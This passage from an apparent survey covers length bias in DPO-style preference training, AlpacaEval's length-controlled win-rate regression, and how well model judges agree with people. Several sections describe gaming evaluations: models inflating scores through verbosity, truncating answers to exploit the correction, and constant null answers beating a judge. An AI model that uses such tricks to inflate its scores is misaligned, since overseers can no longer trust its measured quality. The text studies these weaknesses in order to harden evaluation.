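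To show that the loss itself was at fault, they split UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 answer pairs, into one subset in which the chosen answer was always longer and another in which it was always shorter. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on each subset and tested it on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. Plain DPO raised the model's average score from 49.7 to 51.0 when the chosen answers were longer, but lowered it to 40.6 when they were shorter. With SamPO, training on the subset with shorter chosen answers left the average at 49.7, so SamPO prevented the drop but did not improve the average. When trained on the full data, the model averaged 52.8 with SamPO and 52.0 with DPO.

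Equal token counts don't guarantee short answers. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO's averaged 70 tokens and plain DPO's 54.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep all the tokens but count some of them less. Their method is called LD-DPO. If the shorter answer in a pair has $l_p$ tokens, the first $l_p$ tokens of the longer one count in full and the rest are discounted by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it $\alpha$, though it has nothing to do with Park's charge):

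$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \le l_p} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i > l_p} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the question and the tokens before it. The method is plain DPO when $\lambda = 1$ and ignores everything past the shared length when $\lambda = 0$, including any conclusion the longer answer reaches there. The best $\lambda$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.5. Lower values made answers only slightly shorter and reduced scores, which is some evidence that the later part of a long answer contains preference information worth learning. The best $\lambda$ was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so developers have to tune it for each model.

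The theoretical argument for LD-DPO is weaker than its results. Liu and colleagues compare the derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the probability of each answer in a pair. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so their derivatives are much larger, and from this they infer that DPO favors long winning answers. But DPO's loss contains log-probabilities, and its derivatives with respect to those are equal in size, so the imbalance comes at least partly from the choice of variable.

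### Averaging over tokens

SimPO drops the reference model altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score an answer by its average log-probability per token, and require the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

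Dividing by length matters because each token adds a negative number to the total. If the average token has a log-probability of −1, a 200-token answer totals −200 and a 150-token answer totals −150. For the longer answer to score higher on totals, training would have to make up a deficit of 50, which it can do by inflating the probability of long text generally. When the totals are divided by length, both answers start at −1.

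Meng and colleagues tested each part of SimPO by removing it. On Mistral-7B, an open model, full SimPO reached an LC win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval, against 15.1% for DPO. Removing the margin lowered SimPO's rate to 16.8%. Removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9%, as the model began to write long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. But a lower correlation need not mean shorter answers. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter.

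SimPO's loss has no length penalty and no term that keeps the model near its starting point. When another group, Lu and colleagues, trained Pythia 2.8B with it on the dialogue data, answers became too short instead of too long, averaging 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred reply in the data offered to send some links, but the model answered only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the short answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so a judge that usually favors longer answers can also reward a model for leaving things out. On the Reddit summaries, however, SimPO's win rate was only 33%.

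### Comparing the methods

Three of these papers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and reported LC win rates on AlpacaEval. Their training data and settings differed, and Liu and colleagues used a later GPT-4 judge, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| LC win rate (%) | Meng and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 22.9 | 38.3 |
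| DPO | 40.3 | 23.2 | 40.2 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 41.1 | 27.4 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| SamPO | – | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| LD-DPO | – | – | 44.0 |

Each paper's own method scored highest. SimPO beat DPO by 4.4 points in one paper and by 8.1 in another, but scored 1.1 points lower in the third. Tuning probably accounts for some of these differences. For example, Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ for LD-DPO but reported a single setting each for SimPO and length-regularised DPO.

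Length-regularised DPO beat plain DPO in all three columns, though by less than a point in two of them. With other starting models, it often did worse. On Tülu 2, Lu and colleagues found that it shortened answers from 372 tokens to 250 but lowered the LC win rate from 15.0% to 13.4%. On Pythia and the dialogue data, they found that it barely shortened answers, from 250 tokens to 246, although Park and colleagues had reported a clear reduction with the same model and data.

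DPO lengthens answers by different amounts in different experiments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer length rose from 326 to 393 tokens in Liu's experiments but only from 421 to 422 in Lu's. Lu and colleagues suggest that Meta's extensive training had already stabilised the length. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024, so it is a weak basis for choosing a penalty for a current large model.

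### Penalties in repeated training

The DPO experiments described so far train a model once on a fixed set of pairs. Developers can also train in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model selects the better ones, and the developers use these selections for DPO training. Any bias towards longer answers can then build up over the rounds.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of online preference learning with Mistral-7B and compared ways to limit response length. One method subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score before choosing the preferred response, and another used length-regularised DPO with $\alpha = 0.01$.

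| Method | LC win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| With a charge on the reward | 12.19% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| With length-regularised DPO | 13.07% | 1,613 | 6.80 |
| Preference feature preservation | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The length penalty on the reward shortened answers by about 1%, and length-regularised DPO shortened them by about 6%. Neither raised the length-controlled win rate. Stronger penalties might have shortened answers more, although Kim and colleagues say that 0.01 was the best setting they tried.

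Their own method has no length term in its loss. It uses GPT-4o to infer why people chose each winner in the original data, such as for its clarity, tone or depth. It then keeps the mix of these reasons constant over the rounds by writing them into the instructions the model receives before each question. The resulting answers were 31% shorter than those from repeated DPO.

Much of that difference existed before the rounds began. A model trained once on the original pairs wrote 1,135 characters with these instructions and 1,409 without them. Four rounds then added about 5% to the length under the new method and 21% under ordinary repeated DPO. The method did slow the growth, but the 31% figure overstates the effect. It also differed from repeated DPO in choosing winners with the model's implicit reward instead of an external reward model.

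### Checking the gains without the same judge

Nearly all of these gains were measured with GPT-4 models as judges, which may share the bias that the training is meant to remove. The choice of benchmark can also change which method looks better. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with CPO, another preference method, whose answers were about 50% longer on average across their experiments. CPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (22.6% to 21.0%), a set of 500 technical questions evaluated without a length correction, but SimPO scored higher on AlpacaEval's LC win rate (32.1% to 23.8%).

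Lu and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen1.5-72B, much larger than the others, and had 30 annotators mark answers as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers averaged 70.0% for the starting model, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The largest improvement over DPO was on logic and mathematics questions, from 73.3% to 83.6%. Extra length doesn't make a wrong solution correct, so annotators had less opportunity to reward verbosity on these questions than in an open-ended comparison. These human judgments are better evidence of a real gain than another GPT-4 win rate, though they concern one model and one method.

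None of these measures covers safety. Kim and colleagues tested their models on paired answers that people had labelled for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and recorded how often each model's implicit reward favoured the right answer. Over four rounds of ordinary repeated DPO, accuracy on honesty and harmlessness fell markedly, even though the LC win rate finished well above that of the model trained once. A developer who watched only the LC win rate would have seen steady progress and missed this decline. With Kim and colleagues' own method, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 0.47 to 0.73. The test measures which of two given answers a model favours, not what it writes, so it can't show that ordinary repeated DPO had made the model more dangerous to use.

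## Adjusting win rates for length by regression

The length-controlled (LC) win rate, reported in many of the DPO experiments, estimates how often the AlpacaEval judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Their method fits a regression to the judge's existing verdicts, estimates how much length contributed to them, and recalculates the win rate without that contribution.

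AlpacaEval's designers at first made no correction for length, because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. The benchmark was then only a tool for developing one model, Alpaca. Once other developers began competing on its leaderboard, they could use length to gain points that human readers would probably not have given. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a general problem, in which a feature such as length can predict human preferences well at first but become a worse guide when developers optimise for it.

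### The three terms of the regression

For each instruction $x$, the regression predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the answer of model $m$ to that of baseline $b$:

$$q = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

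The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a sum of zero gives 50% and a larger sum gives a higher probability.

The model term is the advantage that remains when length and instruction contribute nothing. The instruction term accounts for differences in how well models do on different tasks. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients set how strongly that difficulty affects the result. For example, if the baseline is much better at coding than at anything else, the term can explain a run of losses on coding questions. Its main purpose is to make the other estimates more precise.

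The length term first divides the difference in length by its standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 0 means that the two are equally long. The tanh function then flattens large differences. It turns 0.5 into 0.46, 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, so extra text counts most when the answers are of similar length and hardly at all when one is already far longer. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected strongly diminishing returns to length. But tanh never decreases, so it can't represent the drop that *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found when GPT-4's answers grew from about 700 words to 900.

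The formula also preserves the symmetry of the raw win rate. Every term is zero when the baseline is compared with itself and changes sign when the two models are swapped.

To get the LC win rate, the evaluator sets the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averages what is left over all the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

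Suppose that the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.9, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length then contributes 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.69, bringing the sum to 0.49 and the raw win rate to 62%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the length-controlled win rate is 45%, so the model beats the baseline only on the raw score. If its answers were three standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise to 67%, but the controlled one would still be 45%.

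### Fitting the coefficients

Dubois and colleagues choose the regression's coefficients to minimise the cross-entropy between the judge's probability $f$ and the predicted probability $q$. For one comparison this is $-f\log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q$ equals $f$. A leaderboard with $M$ models and $N$ instructions needs three coefficients per model and one per instruction, or $3M + N$. With 128 models and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, there are 1,189 coefficients to estimate from 103,040 comparisons.

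The researchers fit the regression in two steps. They first fit all the models jointly, with the instruction coefficient fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulties $\gamma_x$. They then use those difficulties and the 805 verdicts on each model to fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for that model separately, so a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. To avoid overfitting, they penalise large coefficients (regularisation) and check the fit on held-out data.

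The regression estimates the length coefficient $\phi$ by comparing a model's results on different questions. If the model tends to win where its answer is much longer than the baseline's and to lose where it is shorter, $\phi$ is large. The method therefore needs the length difference to vary. If a model writes almost exactly 500 characters more than the baseline every time, its length term is nearly constant, and the regression fits the data equally well whether it attributes the model's success to length or to the model term. The penalty on $\phi$ makes it favour the model term, so this model would keep most of its advantage from length.

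The fitted coefficients can also predict the LC win rate between two models that the judge never compared. If model A has a model term of −0.2 and model B has one of −0.8, and the instruction terms cancel, A's predicted LC win rate against B is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%. Dubois and colleagues use this method to recompute the whole leaderboard with any other model as the baseline. The prediction assumes that strength against GPT-4 Turbo carries over to other opponents.

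### Sensitivity to prompts

Using six models, Dubois and colleagues measured how much a request for concise or detailed answers still affects the score after length control.

| Win rate in %, raw / LC | Concise prompt | No extra request | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
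| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range shrinks from 41 points to just under 10. A verbose prompt then gives almost no advantage, but a concise one still lowers the win rate by eight points.

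GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral are the most favourable cases. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the range shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. The correction looks better in relative terms, because it also raises most of these models' scores. The standard deviation across the three prompts falls from 25% of the average score to 10%. A prompt can still change the order of two models, however. With no extra request, GPT-4 leads Claude 2.1 by about five points on the LC score, but Claude draws level with a verbose prompt.

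### Agreement with human votes

A score that ignored the answers would also be insensitive to length, so Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. A model's places in the two rankings typically differ by nearly four at a correlation of 0.94 and by about two at 0.98.

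The improvement is plausible but not certain. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also compared several corrections on the same data, which makes the best result look slightly better than it would on new models. They treat the Arena as a "silver standard" because its visitors may respond more to surface features than to qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual accuracy.

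The correction changed some models' scores and rankings substantially. On the leaderboard of March 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against 2,049 for the baseline. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Scores fell for several open models that had gone through preference training. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias, though they did not test whether any developer had done so on purpose.

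### Truncated answers

A developer can also exploit the correction itself by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The model then loses on nearly every question where its answer was cut and wins on the few where the lengths match. A regression fitted to these results attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win far more often if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. This prediction is wrong because the cut answers were poor at full length.

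Dubois and colleagues tried this by truncating GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, equivalent to about 30 clear wins out of 805. Length control alone raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes as much of a model's losses as possible to the model term and only the rest to length. The penalty lowered the score to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

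That is still more than three times the raw score. An honest model could benefit in the same way if it replies with one line whenever it can't answer and in full whenever it can, because it would also tend to lose with short replies and win with long ones. Part of its adjusted score would then be credit for answers it could not have written.

Length control does not correct weaknesses in the judge that are unrelated to length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that giving the same text in answer to every question achieved a raw win rate of 76.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

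### Two other corrections

Members of the AlpacaEval community had proposed simpler corrections. One, the length-balanced win rate, is the average of two win rates: one for questions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's, and one for questions where it was shorter. For example, a model might win 60% of the 700 questions where its answer is longer and 40% of the 105 where it is shorter. Its raw win rate would be 57%, but its length-balanced win rate would be 50%.

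Half of that result comes from only 105 questions, so it is less precise than the raw win rate. Truncation exploits the same weakness by putting almost all the bad answers in the shorter group. The longer group then contains only a few very good answers, which count for half of the score.

The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The version that worked best used a logistic curve. The metric is easy to compute, but it is no longer a win rate, because it can fall outside the range of 0% to 100%, and swapping the two models may not turn a score of 70% into 30%.

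| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is worse than the length-controlled one in every column. The case against length normalisation is weaker. It resists truncation better than the regression, and the gap between 0.96 and 0.98 is probably within the range of chance, since the test could not clearly separate even 0.94 from 0.98. Dubois and colleagues concede that length normalisation performs surprisingly well. They preferred the regression partly because its result can still be interpreted as a win rate and partly because it estimates a defined causal quantity. The regression can also include other features, such as the presence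 of lists, and evaluators have since used similar regressions on human votes.

### Useful detail and padding

The causal quantity is a controlled direct effect. The total effect of one variable on another includes every path between them, while a direct effect leaves out the paths that run through a third variable. (*Walk the Talk?* (2025), which studies whether models explain their own decisions faithfully, relies on the same distinction.) Replacing the baseline with another model affects the verdict partly by changing the length of the answers. The raw win rate includes this path through length, which the LC win rate is meant to exclude.

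Removing the effect of length on win rates makes sense if the extra length is padding. But if longer answers win mainly because they carry more information, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues, holding length equal also removes some of the credit for that information.

In the worked example, length contributed 0.69 to the sum. Suppose that half of this came from steps and warnings that readers needed. A fair correction would remove only the other half, and the win rate would be 54%, not 45%. If more than 29% of the length effect came from text that readers needed, the model is better than the baseline, and if less, it is worse. The regression can't estimate this share because it measures only the length of the extra text.

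Even for an evaluator who wants to exclude length completely, the estimate has a further problem, because the lengths were not assigned at random. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models handle causal statistics, illustrates this problem with pupils' exercise and test results. Family income influences both, so an analysis that leaves it out attributes some of income's effect to exercise. Content can confound AlpacaEval in the same way, since a model that knows a lot about a question is likely to give an answer that is both longer and better. The regression accounts for how hard the question is for the baseline, but not for how much the tested model had to say about it, so $\phi$ can include some of the effect of the answer's quality.

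The regression's design makes this likely, because it fits a separate length coefficient for each model even though the same judge evaluates all the answers. If $\phi$ measured only the judge's preference for length, it should be roughly equal for every model. Some of the variation could come from the kind of text that different models add, but some probably reflects how strongly length and quality are correlated in each model's answers. An inflated $\phi$ lowers the adjusted win rates of models that write more than the baseline too far and raises those of models that write less too far.

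Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a "simplifying assumption". They make it because they think an evaluation should put content above style, and because people usually want to know about a model, not about a model together with its prompt. Their evidence is that length control slightly raised the ranking's correlation with human votes in the Arena. The correlation should have fallen if length control had removed more useful detail than padding.

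This defence of the method is reasonable on average but weaker for any single model, because a correction can improve a ranking of 38 models and still be unfair to a model whose long answers are worth reading. Comparing answers at matched length avoids some of the guesswork, since the judge sees real answers of similar length, but it also gives no credit for useful detail that needs more space.

The researchers also note that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt, and that they did not try to solve any other problem with model judges. AlpacaEval's documentation describes the length bias as only partially mitigated. It also mentions that automatic judges tend to prefer answers from models similar to themselves, a bias that length control does not remove.

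### Comparing versions of one model

Researchers often cite the 0.98 correlation to justify using the LC win rate to decide whether a new training method improved a model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a paper about the data that DPO needs, reports the LC win rate because it "correlates best with Chatbot Arena". But the correlation was computed across 38 models from many developers, on a leaderboard where scores range from about 2% to 50%. A benchmark can rank models well across such a wide range and still misorder two versions of a model whose scores differ by a point or two.

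The formula for rank correlation makes this concrete. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the first of 38 ranked models is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every model is one place out and 19 neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. The squared rank differences add up to only 38, so the Spearman correlation with the original ranking is still 0.996. A benchmark could therefore put half of all neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and still correlate with the Arena more strongly than AlpacaEval does. Ranks can also exaggerate tiny differences in score. When Dubois and colleagues applied length control, the open model Guanaco 13B lost half a percentage point and fell 12 places, because so many weak models had almost the same score.

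Preference training often uses verdicts from a model judge, so the trained version of a model may have learned to produce features other than length that the judge scores highly, such as a particular format or tone. A similar judge will then reward these features in the test. The correlation across developers doesn't rule this out, because unrelated models may not differ in this way. In Meng and colleagues' results, for instance, length-regularised DPO scores 0.8 points above plain DPO on the LC win rate. Even without sampling error, that difference would not establish that people prefer the regularised model.

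Sampling error is also sizable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same answers from ten models ten times, with its randomness setting at zero. The verdicts should have been identical, but on AlpacaEval's questions the flip rate was 5.3%. Most of these changes cancelled out, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. The limited number of questions mattered more. Depending on the benchmark, four to six of the nine gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were too small to be statistically significant. Ayyagari used raw win rates, but length control could not have made the individual verdicts more stable, because it adjusts only the overall win rate.

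Even when a difference is real, the reason for it can be hard to work out. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, the current version of the benchmark. The paper suggests that the length correction caused this, because the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the alternative. However, the regression removes an estimated advantage from length rather than applying a fixed penalty, so two versions that are equally good apart from their length should get about the same score. A lower score for the longer version suggests either that its answers were worse in some other way or that the regression overestimated $\phi$, and the LC win rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

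### Use in 2025 and 2026

The LC win rate remains a common measure in research on preference training. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which modifies DPO, follows the official procedure. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports the LC win rate, the raw win rate and a "discrete" win rate, which converts each of the judge's probabilities into a win or a loss.

Reporting raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates together is useful because training can raise one while lowering the other. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compared several preference methods using the benchmark's older and weaker baseline. Most raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the LC win rate. The best method on both measures, APO-hinge-zero, reached a raw win rate of about 36% and an LC win rate of about 17%.

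Researchers have also applied the regression to other tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for answers adapted to a particular user. Equal length is a less natural standard there, because the answer should match the amount of detail that user wants. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for translation and finds LC scores within one or two points of the raw ones. This is unsurprising, because the source text largely determines how long a good translation can be. The paper reports only raw win rates for each translation direction because, by its account, the method needs about 400 items per comparison.

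Ayyagari treats AlpacaEval 2 as one of three standard leaderboards in published research on post-training, but objects that such leaderboards give single scores without a margin of error. The audit also gives a rough idea of how often length control changes a conclusion. It checked 15 expected results between pairs of models, such as a newer model beating an older one, and the outcome depended on length control in only two.

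The official version of the benchmark relies on a withdrawn model, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, as both its judge and its baseline. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company withdrew the model from its API on 26 March 2026. The page also lists the same model for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the later entry was redundant because the model was already gone.

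The baseline's saved answers and the old verdicts are still usable, so anyone can recalculate LC scores for models that the judge assessed before March. A new model needs a new judge, and its score won't be on the old scale. When Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on the same five models, the order stayed the same, but Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself. These differences are larger than most gains that papers on preference training report. The saved instruction difficulties also come from the retired judge's verdicts, so a team that changes judges would need to rejudge a range of older models to fit the regression properly.

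## Comparing judges with human labels and known answers

Switching judges can change a model's win rate more than most new training methods do, so evaluators need a way to tell whether a judge's verdicts are right. They usually compare the verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers, or use questions with a known correct answer. How good the judge looks depends on which measure of agreement they use, how they treat ties and how different the compared answers are.

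### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. If people accept 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time but never catches a bad answer.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

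$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The judge that accepts everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another judge accepts 90 of the 100 answers, as people do, and agrees with them on 85 good answers and 5 bad ones. Its raw agreement is also 90%, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44. If people and the judge had each accepted half the answers, with the same 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.80.

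Krippendorff's alpha follows the same principle but also handles numerical scales and more than two raters. For scores, evaluators often use rank correlation, which compares only their order. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than people do has a perfect rank correlation with them but never matches their scores. This error is harmless when the task is to pick the better of two answers, but not when an answer has to reach a fixed pass mark.

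### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench annotators

The historical case for model judges comes largely from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers, casting about 3,000 votes. The table gives the agreement on the first part of each question.

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
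| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. If 90% of people prefer the same answer on every question, two people picked at random agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

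The 85% also leaves out over a third of the comparisons, because GPT-4 and the person both named a winner in only 859 of 1,343 cases. Leaving out ties especially raises the agreement rates of weak judges, because Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time and GPT-4 87% when ties were left out. With ties included, the figures were 54% and 64%.

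Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so many of the comparisons were easy. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports a harder case, in which GPT-4.1 and Arena voters named the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times. That is 68% agreement when both chose a winner. The questions, models and prompt all differed from those of 2023, but the newer judge still often disagreed with voters. GPT-4.1 also called a tie on only 4.25% of the questions, so it often picked a winner where voters had not.

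When annotators disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict. The annotators found the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues think this means GPT-4 can help people judge better, though it could also mean that people defer to a fluent explanation.

Mathematics questions have known answers, so they can be used to check a judge without relying on opinion. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it solved each problem first and then used its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

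### Newer judges on the same questions

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, as part of an audit of about 541,000 verdicts. The judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figures leave out questions that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. If the three verdicts were equally common, the best kappa, 0.51 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, would correspond to about 67% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023.

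Judges have improved much more on questions with known answers. The audit also used JudgeBench, 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.465 | 0.283 |

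These five are almost indistinguishable on MT-Bench. Its labels record people's preferences, and where people disagree, no judge can match them all, so a more capable judge scores hardly any higher. Llama ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with people could end up with one that often misses wrong answers.

Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts is an even weaker test. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent judge across repeated runs, with an alpha of 0.992, but reversing the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. The same reversal changed about 2% of the JudgeBench verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so some judges may do better in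 normal use.

### Replacing the judge or adding more

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer or larger judges are more accurate, using four sizes of Qwen3, four successive releases of MiniMax M2 and four datasets of labelled answers. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a statistically clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the next (4 billion). The benefit of size also varied by dataset. On LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 to 68% for the largest. On PandaLM, a broader set, the smallest scored 78% and the largest 77%.

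Another common remedy is a jury, in which several judges vote. Voting works well if the judges make independent mistakes. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time would then produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority fails too. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each question its own probability $q$ that a judge gets it right:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

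Here $p$ is the average accuracy of a single judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When $\rho$ is near 0, $q$ is about the same for every question. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the judges either all get a question right or all get it wrong in almost every case, so extra votes add little. With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.7$, a jury of three is right 70.4% of the time, less than half a percentage point better than a single judge.

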